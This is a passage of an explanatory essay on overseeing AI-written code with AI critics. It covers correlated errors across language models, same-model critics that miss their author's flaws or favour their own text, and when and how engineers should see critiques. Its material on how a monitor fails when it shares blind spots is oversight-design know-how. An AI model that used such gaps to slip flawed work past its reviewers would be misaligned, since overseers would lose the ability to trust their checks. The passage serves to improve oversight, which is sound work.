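- Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies in which the AI and human partners performed equally well. People saw the AI partners as less competent but did not differ significantly in how much they relied on them.
- *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the difference in persuasiveness between messages by language models and by humans at 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.
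- In two forecasting experiments reported in *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people tended to choose advisors that combined human and algorithmic input. The source they chose made no difference to how far they then revised their forecasts.

However, a meta-analysis summarised in AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only judged its content. The preference weakened when the decision mattered less to them personally, which may be more true of routine code review than of a medical choice.

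For most reviews, then, a company can choose the critic that finds more flaws with fewer false alarms, without worrying much about whether it is human. The main exception is when the overseer is an expert. Engineers are more like Logg and colleagues' forecasters than like lay participants, so they may discount a good AI critic too much.

### What another critic adds

Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that an output is right. A critic objects to 70% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 such outputs, 800 are right and 200 are wrong, so the critic objects to 160 right ones and 140 wrong ones. After an objection, the engineer should be 160/300, or 53%, sure that the output is right.

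The engineer now asks another critic with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first critic's, it objects to 32 of the 160 right outputs (20%) and 98 of the 140 wrong ones (70%). Two objections therefore lower the engineer's confidence that an output is right to 32/130, or 25%. But if the new critic is a copy of the first, it objects to all 300 outputs, and confidence stays at 53%.

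Two critics are independent if their errors are unrelated. Among sound outputs, for example, a false alarm by one critic should not make a false alarm by the other more likely. Independent critics may still agree often, because both respond to real flaws.

Real critics fall between these extremes. Suppose the added critic repeats the first critic's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half. Among the outputs the first critic objected to, it then objects to 96 of the 160 right ones and 119 of the 140 wrong ones. Two objections leave the engineer 45% sure that the output is right, which is much closer to the result for a copy than for an independent critic. Shared errors have this effect because two independent critics rarely raise the same false alarm. Here the overlap triples shared false alarms, from 32 to 96, but raises the number of flaws both critics catch by only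 about a fifth.

The table shows what happens to the 300 outputs that drew an objection if the engineer rejects whatever is more likely wrong than right.

| Added critic | Confidence after both object | Correct decisions out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 53% | 160 |
| Equally accurate, copies half the time | 45% | 183 |
| Less accurate, independent | 34% | 197 |
| Equally accurate, independent | 25% | 226 |

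The less accurate critic in the third row objects to 55% of wrong outputs and 25% of right ones. It is worse than the original critic on both counts, yet it helps the engineer more than a critic that is as accurate as the original but shares half of its verdicts. Even an independent critic adds no information if it objects to right and wrong outputs equally often.

An independent critic can also clear an output, which a copy of the original critic can never do. If the equally accurate independent critic does not object to an output that the original critic challenged, the engineer's confidence goes back up from 53% to 75%.

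The critic's errors may also overlap with those of the system that wrote the output. Suppose the critic runs on the same model as the coding system and so misses many of the flaws that model tends to make. It now catches only 30% of them and still objects to 20% of sound changes. It does not object to 640 sound changes and 140 flawed ones, so the engineer should be 82% confident in a change it approves, barely more than before the review. An engineer who still believes that the critic catches 70% of flaws will be 91% confident, and the approved changes will contain about twice as many flaws as this engineer expects.

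### What people do with several opinions

Overseers would need to notice these differences to use several critics well. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, tested what people do with two, four or eight opinions. In their first experiment, 170 students estimated the dates of 24 historical events. They then saw estimates drawn at random from a pool of 90 estimates by other students and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy.

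Two opinions reduced the average error by 27%, four by 28% and eight by 33%, so most of the benefit came from the first two. Even with eight opinions available, participants kept their original answer 40% of the time, although fewer than 5% of original answers were correct.

Yaniv and Milyavsky then compared participants' final answers with simple rules for combining opinions. With four or eight opinions, the best match was "egocentric trimming", which discards the one or two opinions furthest from the participant's own and averages the rest. Taking the median of all the opinions, or discarding those furthest from the group, gave more accurate answers than the participants did. Both of these methods limit the effect of extreme opinions, including the participant's own.

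An engineer might put the chance that a change is flawed at 10%, while four critics put it at 20%, 60%, 70% and 80%. If the engineer ignores the two highest figures for being too far from 10% and averages the rest, the result is 30% and the change goes through. The median of all five is 60%, and three of the four critics thought the change was probably flawed.

In a second experiment, 75 students saw two computer-generated opinions, one near their own and one further away. They gave their own answer an average weight of 0.71, compared with 0.33 under equal weighting. The more knowledgeable half gave it 0.83 and the rest 0.60. Adding critics therefore doesn't stop knowledgeable people from discounting advice.

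A company could avoid egocentric trimming by showing its engineers the median of the critics' figures. This works better for estimates than for bugs. If three critics see nothing wrong and a fourth has found a line that charges customers twice, the median hides the fourth critic's objection, which an engineer needs to check however far it is from the others.

People also find agreement reassuring when they should not. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) reports an experiment in which participants estimated the calories in foods and stated their confidence. They then saw three advisors' opinions, revised their estimates and bet on their accuracy, according to the description of the method quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*. The study found that participants were more accurate when the opinions were independent, but more confident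 when the opinions depended on one another and agreed.

An engineer who sees the same objection from two copies of a critic may feel 75% sure of a flaw when the evidence supports only 47%. Two copies that both approve a change are probably more dangerous, because nothing prompts the engineer to look further. Independent critics will disagree more often, and a company that treats their disagreements as a defect may replace them with critics that agree because they share blind spots.

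### How often language models share errors

An overseer can seek independence by buying critics from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this makes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

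On the smaller leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13%. After adjusting for other characteristics, models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. Agreement also rose with accuracy, by more than 5 points on the smaller leaderboard for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy.

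A different brand is therefore weak evidence of independence. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

More recent results also show that models' errors overlap heavily. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because a vote can also do worse than its best member when the other voters are weaker. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often rejected a correct answer that was available.

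Models can also be confident in the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is small, and not every comparison was statistically significant. Some of the shared errors may also come from faulty questions, according to the paper. If an answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right answer, which could also explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement in Kim and colleagues' data.

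The share of identical wrong answers also doesn't show how often two models fail together. Suppose there are two pairs of models, and each model gets 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong. In the first pair, both models are wrong on 20 questions and give the same wrong answer to 12 of them. In the second, both are wrong on 80 and give the same wrong answer to 48. The share is 60% for both pairs, but the second pair is far less useful as a source of independent opinions.

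*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that captures the difference. It divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. The first pair scores 12/180, or about 7%, and the second 48/120, or 40%.

All these figures come from models answering questions, whereas a critic reviews someone else's answer. A model may spot a mistake in another's reasoning that it would have made itself. High error overlap on exam questions is a reason to test two critics for shared errors, but it doesn't measure their overlap in code review.

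### Critics from the same model family

A critic that uses the same model as the author could be too lenient because it shares the author's errors. It could also favour text that resembles its own, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Disguising who wrote the output might reduce this favouritism, but it would not help the critic recognise errors it shares with the author.

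Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. These judge models overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. The overestimate was especially large when the judge and the graded model came from the same company. Favouritism in the ordinary sense can't explain this result, because the judge only supplied the answer key and was never shown which model had written which answer.

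The largest study of AI systems reviewing AI-written code does not settle the matter. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers 248,641 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that AI products both wrote and reviewed. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269, with some receiving both kinds of review. Copilot reviewed about 96% of the Copilot-written changes in the data, so it is common for a product to review its own code.

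Three of the four products with enough data left more comments on code written by the same product:

| Reviewer | Comments per change, other products' code | Comments per change, own product's code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |

This difference is not evidence of either favouritism or strictness, because a comment may be a serious objection or a remark about style, and the study did not check whether the comments were correct. A minority of heavily commented changes produced most of the difference, and the two groups may have differed in size, programming language and project. A different product is also not necessarily a different critic, since two products can run on the same model. One product can also run on several models.

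Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a better test, inserting known defects into realistic changes and comparing reviewers that share the author's model with reviewers that do not. A company can run a similar test by recording each critic's verdict on outputs it knows to be sound or flawed. With 800 sound changes and 200 flawed ones, two independent critics with the error rates above would both raise a false alarm on about 32 of the sound changes and both miss about 18 of the flawed ones. If the counts are closer to 96 and 39, the critics behave as if one copied the other's verdict half the time.

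In this test, bugs planted by a person can show whether two critics overlap with each other, but they may hide an overlap between a critic and the coding system. Such a critic misses the flaws that the coding system makes, and a person planting bugs may choose quite different ones. The company should therefore also include flaws that the coding system produced and that someone found later, by testing or after release, and compare how many of these each critic catches.

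### When the first advisor expects a second opinion

*Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) shows that, among people, a critic can affect the quality of the work it reviews. We have assumed so far that it doesn't. In the paper's experiments, an advisee saw nine dots from a grid of 900 and had to estimate how many of the 900 were filled. The correct number was 301. The first advisor saw the whole grid and, in three of the four experiments, was told the answer. This advisor earned more if the advisee guessed too high, while a second advisor earned money only if the advisee was accurate.

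In the first experiment, advisors who knew that the advisee would get a second opinion overstated the number of dots by 173 on average. Advisors whose advisee would not get one, or who did not know about it, overstated the number by 105. Advisors who knew about the second opinion also admitted to caring more about their own payoff and less about helping the advisee.

In the second experiment, advisees in one group could buy a second opinion for $2. This option increased first advisors' overstatement about as much as a guaranteed second opinion did. They overstated the number of dots by 173 when the second opinion was optional and 183 when it was guaranteed, compared with 112 when there was none.

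The third experiment varied the quality and price of an optional second opinion. First advisors overstated the number by 70 dots when the second advisor knew the right answer and cost 50 cents. They overstated it by 115 when this well-informed advisor cost $3, and by 142 to 157 when the second advisor had seen the grid for ten seconds. Fear of being exposed by a good, cheap second opinion seems to have restrained first advisors. However, every group had access to a second advisor, so the experiment can't show directly whether having a good one led to better advice than having none.

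In the fourth experiment, first advisors no longer knew the exact answer, and some thought the advisee might return for more rounds. In a single round, advisors who knew of a second opinion overstated the number of dots by 70, and those without one overstated it by 46. When advisors hoped for repeat business, they overstated it by 31 with a second opinion and 37 without, and the difference was not significant. The evidence that repeat business changed the effect of the second opinion was only marginal.

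Advisees still usually gained from the second opinion. In the first experiment, 48% of those with two advisors came within ten dots of the answer, compared with 29% of those with one. In the fourth, the figures were 41% and 22%. The second advisor's honest estimate more than made up for the extra bias it provoked in the first advisor. However, a poor and expensive second opinion cost advisees money without making them more accurate.

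These findings concern people with a financial reason to mislead. The studies of shared errors and AI code review described above did not test whether a language model does worse work when it expects a critic to check it, so they provide no evidence that Sah and Loewenstein's effect occurs in models. A company could test this by giving a coding model the same tasks with and without a notice that a critic will review the result, and counting the flaws before any review. Describing the critic as weak in some notices and strong in others would show whether expecting a weak check does more harm than expecting a strong one, as it did with the human advisors.

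## Deciding when the overseer sees the second opinion

Once a company has picked a critic, it has to decide when its engineers see the critic's view. It can ask them to:

- read the code and record a verdict, then see the critic's comments and revise if they wish
- read the code and the comments together
- read the critic's verdict before they look at the code
- see the comments only if they request them

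Radiologists face a similar choice with AI tools that mark suspicious areas on scans. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls the AI a "second reader" if its results appear after the radiologist has read the scan, and a "concurrent reader" if they are available from the start.

An engineer who records a verdict before seeing the critic's comments cannot copy the critic's mistakes into it, but may be slow to change it afterward. Whether copying mistakes or sticking to a first verdict is the worse problem depends largely on how often the critic is right and how well the engineer would do alone.

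### A second opinion on every decision

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin report three experiments on this question. Online workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI had labelled every review, 15 of them correctly. Participants saw its label next to the review, and some also saw a second opinion. Here, the label is the AI output, the participant is the overseer, and the person who gave the second opinion is the critic.

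In the first experiment, with 428 participants, the second opinions came from earlier workers who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's labels. One group saw opinions from workers who had agreed with the AI on about 77% of the reviews. The agreement rate was about 50% for a second group and about 30% for a third. A control group saw only the AI's label.

All three groups with a second opinion followed the AI less often than the control group did. They over-relied less and under-relied more, and their accuracy did not change significantly. With the critics who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.

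That sounds like a good trade, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. A 12-point improvement on 5 reviews saves 0.6 decisions per participant, while a 6-point loss on 15 reviews costs 0.9. More generally, suppose a safeguard raises accuracy by G points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by L points when the AI is right. It then improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right less often than

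G / (G + L)

Here that is 12.0 / (12.0 + 6.1), or about 66%. Lu and colleagues likewise suggest that second opinions are more likely to reduce accuracy when the AI is better, as in the earlier code-review example.

Their second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the source of the opinion matters. They reused the opinions of the workers who agreed with the AI most and least, telling some participants that these came from another worker and others that they came from another AI. The label made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy. Under-reliance rose in all four groups with a second opinion, over-reliance fell in three, and accuracy fell significantly in two. People had written all the opinions, so the experiment tested only the label, and a real AI critic might make its mistakes on different reviews.

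### Why the extra opinion did not help

Participants reacted to an objection in much the same way whether or not it was justified. According to the statistical model for the first experiment, a typical participant followed a correct AI label about 87% of the time with no second opinion, but 67% of the time when a critic who usually agreed with the AI objected. For incorrect labels, the figure fell from 79% to 55%. Participants did not follow the AI more often when the critic agreed with it.

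Most of the objections were also wrong. The critics who usually agreed with the AI objected to 18% of its correct labels and 40% of its incorrect ones. Over 20 reviews, that makes about 2.7 unjustified objections and 2 justified ones. The critics who rarely agreed with it raised about 10 unjustified objections and fewer than 4 justified ones. They were right about only 42% of the reviews, which is worse than chance. No company would knowingly choose such a critic, so the experiments are better evidence about weak critics than about good ones.

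Participants also spent only 5 to 8 seconds on each review, far too little time to read almost 300 words, so they can't have had much basis for telling good objections from bad ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that they may have treated disagreement as a rough sign of how accurate the AI was, and trusted the AI less in general. An engineer who has time to look at the line of code that a critic complains about should be better able to judge the objection.

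### Asking only when in doubt

Showing second opinions only when the AI is wrong would help, but nobody knows in advance when that is. In their third experiment, with 336 participants, Lu and colleagues let people press a button to see a second opinion, except for a control group that again saw only the AI's label.

Only 31 people (34%) pressed the button at least once when the critics usually agreed with the AI, and 44 (39%) did so when the critics rarely agreed. Under-reliance still rose across the whole group that had the button, including those who never pressed it. Neither over-reliance nor accuracy changed significantly.

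The results looked better among the people who asked for a second opinion, when the researchers compared each of them with a similar member of the control group. The 31 who asked critics who usually agreed with the AI followed its incorrect labels 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, but this difference was not significant. The 44 who asked the other critics also followed incorrect labels less often, but they under-relied more.

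It is hard to know whether the second opinions caused the improvement, because participants chose whether to ask for them. Those who asked had less education and programming knowledge than the rest. The matching accounted for these differences and for age, gender and score on a short reasoning test, but not for unmeasured traits. For example, people who press a button to ask may also read the reviews more carefully. Careful readers would catch more of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct labels, which is what the researchers found. A better test would let everyone ask and then withhold the opinion from a random half of those who did.

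The same problem arises outside the laboratory. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could choose for each examination whether to use software with AI support. Some used that software to read the examinations the AI had already tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the rest. A simple comparison of the two sets would have attributed the results of easier cases to the AI.

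A request button also works only if people can tell when they need help. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people who used the button requested a second opinion on about 51% of the AI's incorrect labels and 47% of its correct ones when the critics usually agreed with the AI. When the critics rarely agreed with it, the figures were about 43% and 37%. The difference between incorrect and correct labels was only marginally significant.

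Seeing an AI's answer may even make people less aware that they need help, and an engineer who misses a flaw but feels confident has no reason to ask for a second opinion. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to give a judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Offering money for good answers raised the rate among those with advice only to 7%.

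### Using advice without an opinion of one's own

Egocentric discounting should be weaker in people who have no opinion of their own to favour. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested this in the calorie experiments mentioned earlier. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. Half gave their own estimate, saw five estimates by other people and answered again. The other half, the "blindfolded" group, saw six estimates by other people but knew the food only by a letter, such as "D".

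The students who knew the food were off by 91 calories on average before they saw the advice and by 76 afterwards. The blindfolded students, who did not know the food, were off by 66. Those who knew the food kept their first answer 52.5% of the time. They had six opinions to draw on but did about as well as the average of two randomly chosen opinions. They were still more confident than the blindfolded students, giving their answers a 56% chance of being close to the truth, compared with 47%.

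The second study did not require its 89 participants to write down a first estimate. Those who knew the food were still less accurate, with an average error of 76 calories compared with 66 for the others. People evidently form an opinion even when nobody asks for one. Removing the box for a provisional verdict from a code-review page would therefore not stop engineers from forming one.

In a third study, with 92 participants, the blindfolded group learned the name of the food after answering and could then revise their answers. Their average error was 64 calories before they learned the name and 66 afterwards, compared with 78 for people who had known it from the start. Learning the name raised the blindfolded group's confidence from 44% to 60% without making them more accurate.

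The blindfold worked partly because the students knew no more than their advisors. Everyone's estimates were about equally good, so the students had little to gain from favouring their own. But an engineer has to read the code to review it, and reading it gives them evidence of their own. A company that wanted only to combine the critics' opinions could use a formula, since a plain average of the six estimates was off by just 55 calories. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that suspending judgment matters less when the decision-maker is the better expert.

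The order in the third study is easier to adopt. An engineer could read several critics' estimates of the chance that the code has a flaw, settle on an estimate, and only then read the code. This makes sense if the critics are independent and about as good as the engineer. With a single critic, the engineer would start from that critic's estimate.

### Committing to a judgment first

The reason for judging first is the opposite worry, that people accept an AI's answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

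Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer, had to click to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table gives the share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

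Cognitive forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but people who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy compared with showing the suggestion at once, which implies that it lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Estimates from the averages suggest that people with a correct suggestion picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than a short wait.

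Judging before seeing the second opinion may also protect only the first judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants used witness statements to judge how likely a defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI gave the wrong assessment in one case out of three. Some participants made their own judgment before seeing the AI's assessment, and others made it afterwards.

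In the first experiment, with 150 people, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right about the case that the AI got wrong, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first. The people who judged first then saw the assessment and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% of them were right at this step, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no lasting benefit from judging first.

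The layout may have contributed to this. At the last step, participants had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment rather than revise their own, so they started from the AI's view. A code-review page could instead keep the engineer's verdict unless the engineer changes it. This design has its own risk, as a study of radiologists shows.

### Experts who see the AI first or second

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them.

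The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised about 5% of the answers where they disagreed with the AI, although the AI was right more often than they were (94% compared with 90%). Those who saw the AI from the start were right 91% of the time, but the study was too small to detect a difference that slight.

On the findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% of the time when it was wrong. Those who judged first were right 94% and 66% of the time, respectively. Judging first therefore protected radiologists somewhat from the AI's mistakes but reduced the benefit of its correct answers. It did not noticeably lengthen the task, but the radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

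They were also less inclined to consult a colleague when the AI disagreed with them. When they had marked a critical finding that the AI had not, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw the AI from the start. Fogliato and colleagues think that people tend not to reopen a finished decision because doing so takes extra effort. Confidence may also make reviewers less willing to change their answers. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after allowing for which of the two was right.

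*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own diagnosis with doctors who saw it afterwards. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work with doctors. The 70 doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85% on average, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%.

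The three-point gap between the two orders was not significant, but the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 9 points. Doctors who saw it second also improved on these parts, with scores rising in 52 cases and falling in 12. Some of that improvement may have come from reconsidering their answers, since the trial had no group that did so without the AI.

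In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was supposed to assess the case without using them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. The AI was apparently repeating the doctors' ideas, so doctors who went first were not getting a fully independent opinion.

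A company can keep the engineer and the critic from influencing each other by running the critic before the engineer records a verdict and hiding the critic's comments until afterwards.

Radiology studies of lung scans point slightly the other way on accuracy. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of research on lung nodules, includes two studies that compared the orders. In these studies, radiologists found about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when they saw the AI's results second, but they took longer. All these differences are small, and neither order is clearly better for every kind of expert work.

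### When each order should win

The break-even formula from the film-review experiment helps explain the mixed results. Each safeguard below protects people from an AI's mistakes but reduces how much they benefit when the AI is right.

| Safeguard | Gain when the AI is wrong | Loss when the AI is right | AI accuracy above which it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second opinion that usually agrees with the AI (Lu and colleagues) | 12 points | 6 points | About 66% |
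| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | 19 points | About 5 points | About 79% |
| Judging X-rays first (Fogliato and colleagues) | 4 points | 2 points | About 67% |

The thresholds are rough, because they rest on small differences between groups and assume that people would react the same way to a better or worse AI. Still, they fit the results. The AI in the carbohydrate study was right 75% of the time, close to the threshold, and forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The AI that read the X-rays was far above the threshold, and radiologists did slightly better when they saw its results immediately. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial was also much better than doctors working without it, and doctors did at least as well when they saw its analysis first.

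An overseer should therefore see the critic's view early if the critic is clearly the better judge and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Time pressure is another reason to show it early, because the overseer may decide before a delayed opinion arrives. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decisions in medical emergencies, participants answered and moved on in 134 of 408 cases before a delayed recommendation appeared.

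Judging first makes more sense when the critic is often wrong, or when the overseer knows things the critic doesn't. Less experienced overseers are most at risk from a critic's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test in which AI software falsely marked aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. The test had only nine readers, though. Agudo and colleagues' results also suggest that judging first might not protect a novice's final decision from a critic's mistakes.

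Showing the critic's opinion only after the engineer has given a first verdict leaves a record of that verdict, which a company needs to measure whether the critic helps. It also makes agreement between the engineer and the critic stronger evidence that they are right, unless the engineer already knew the critic's answer.

Agudo and colleagues propose that a person should judge first, an AI should then check for mistakes, and someone else should settle any disagreement. This addresses both the novice who gives way too easily and the expert who refuses to reconsider, because neither makes the final decision. For experts, Fogliato and colleagues suggest a less demanding alternative: requiring them to write down their reasons when they reject a confident AI result on a critical finding.

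For payment software, the company could show the engineer the critic's comments only when the critic objects to a change the engineer has approved, and send the change to another engineer if the two still disagree. In the earlier example, where 200 of 1,000 changes were flawed, the critic objected to 185 of the 880 changes the engineer had approved. The engineer would have to review about one approval in five again, and roughly half of those objections would be false alarms.

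## What a critique should show the overseer

If the critic objects to a change that the engineer has approved, the company has to decide what the engineer sees. The screen could show only a verdict, such as "this change is flawed", or it could add a confidence score or an explanation. It could also leave out the verdict and show what the critic found, such as a failing test or a passage from the payment provider's manual. Because the engineer has to check every objection, the company must also decide which ones are worth showing.

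### Early critique models

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested one of the first critique models in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked paid labelers to list the flaws in short summaries, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In some summaries, another labeler had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labelers with critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without.

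Help also lowered the labelers' average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Lower ratings are an improvement only if the extra flaws are real. The people who had written the trap summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labelers. But assisted labelers wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

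Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in AI-written code, and CriticGPT caught more of them than did contractors who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

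CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than the contractors did. Critiques with more claims generally included more real bugs and more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, produced critiques about as complete as CriticGPT's own but with fewer false claims. They mainly filtered the model's comments and seldom added their own.

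In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported one, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group, which were probably worse to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure how much the critiques changed people's minds. A fairer comparison would have people review the same flagged answers with and without the critiques.

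OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) described it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* and wrote that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT handled short pieces of code and could not look at the rest of a project, and McAleese and colleagues had themselves reported that its false alarm rate was still high.

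### Evidence without a verdict

These studies tested whether critiques help, but not which part of a critique helps. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examined this by separating the parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The study used 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users. Trained fact-checkers had already established which sentences were accurate. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It repeated this up to 50 times per sentence, using the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

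| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Single rater | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters voting on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The AI was much more accurate than the raters overall, but less accurate where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to the raters was therefore more accurate than using either the AI or the raters for every sentence. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the result.

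The AI was less accurate than the raters who handled these hard sentences, but they could still benefit from its help. To find the best form of help, Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task at the same time, with about 72 different people in each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences.

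| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The last figure follows from the others in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right but worse than chance when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the search results and quotes gained less when the AI was right but lost nothing when it was wrong.

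Raters clearly over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with either the reasoning behind it or a confidence score. Raters who saw only the verdict or only the reasoning were somewhat less accurate on the AI's mistakes, but did not over-rely on it significantly.

### Why the verdict misleads and the quotes do not

A rater who sees the AI's verdict can simply copy it, and an explanation gives them a reason to do so. When the AI has misread a source, its explanation repeats the misreading, so it seems to support the verdict but isn't an independent check on it. A rater who sees only the source may read it correctly. The quotes in this experiment were copied word for word from real web pages, so they could be accurate and useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

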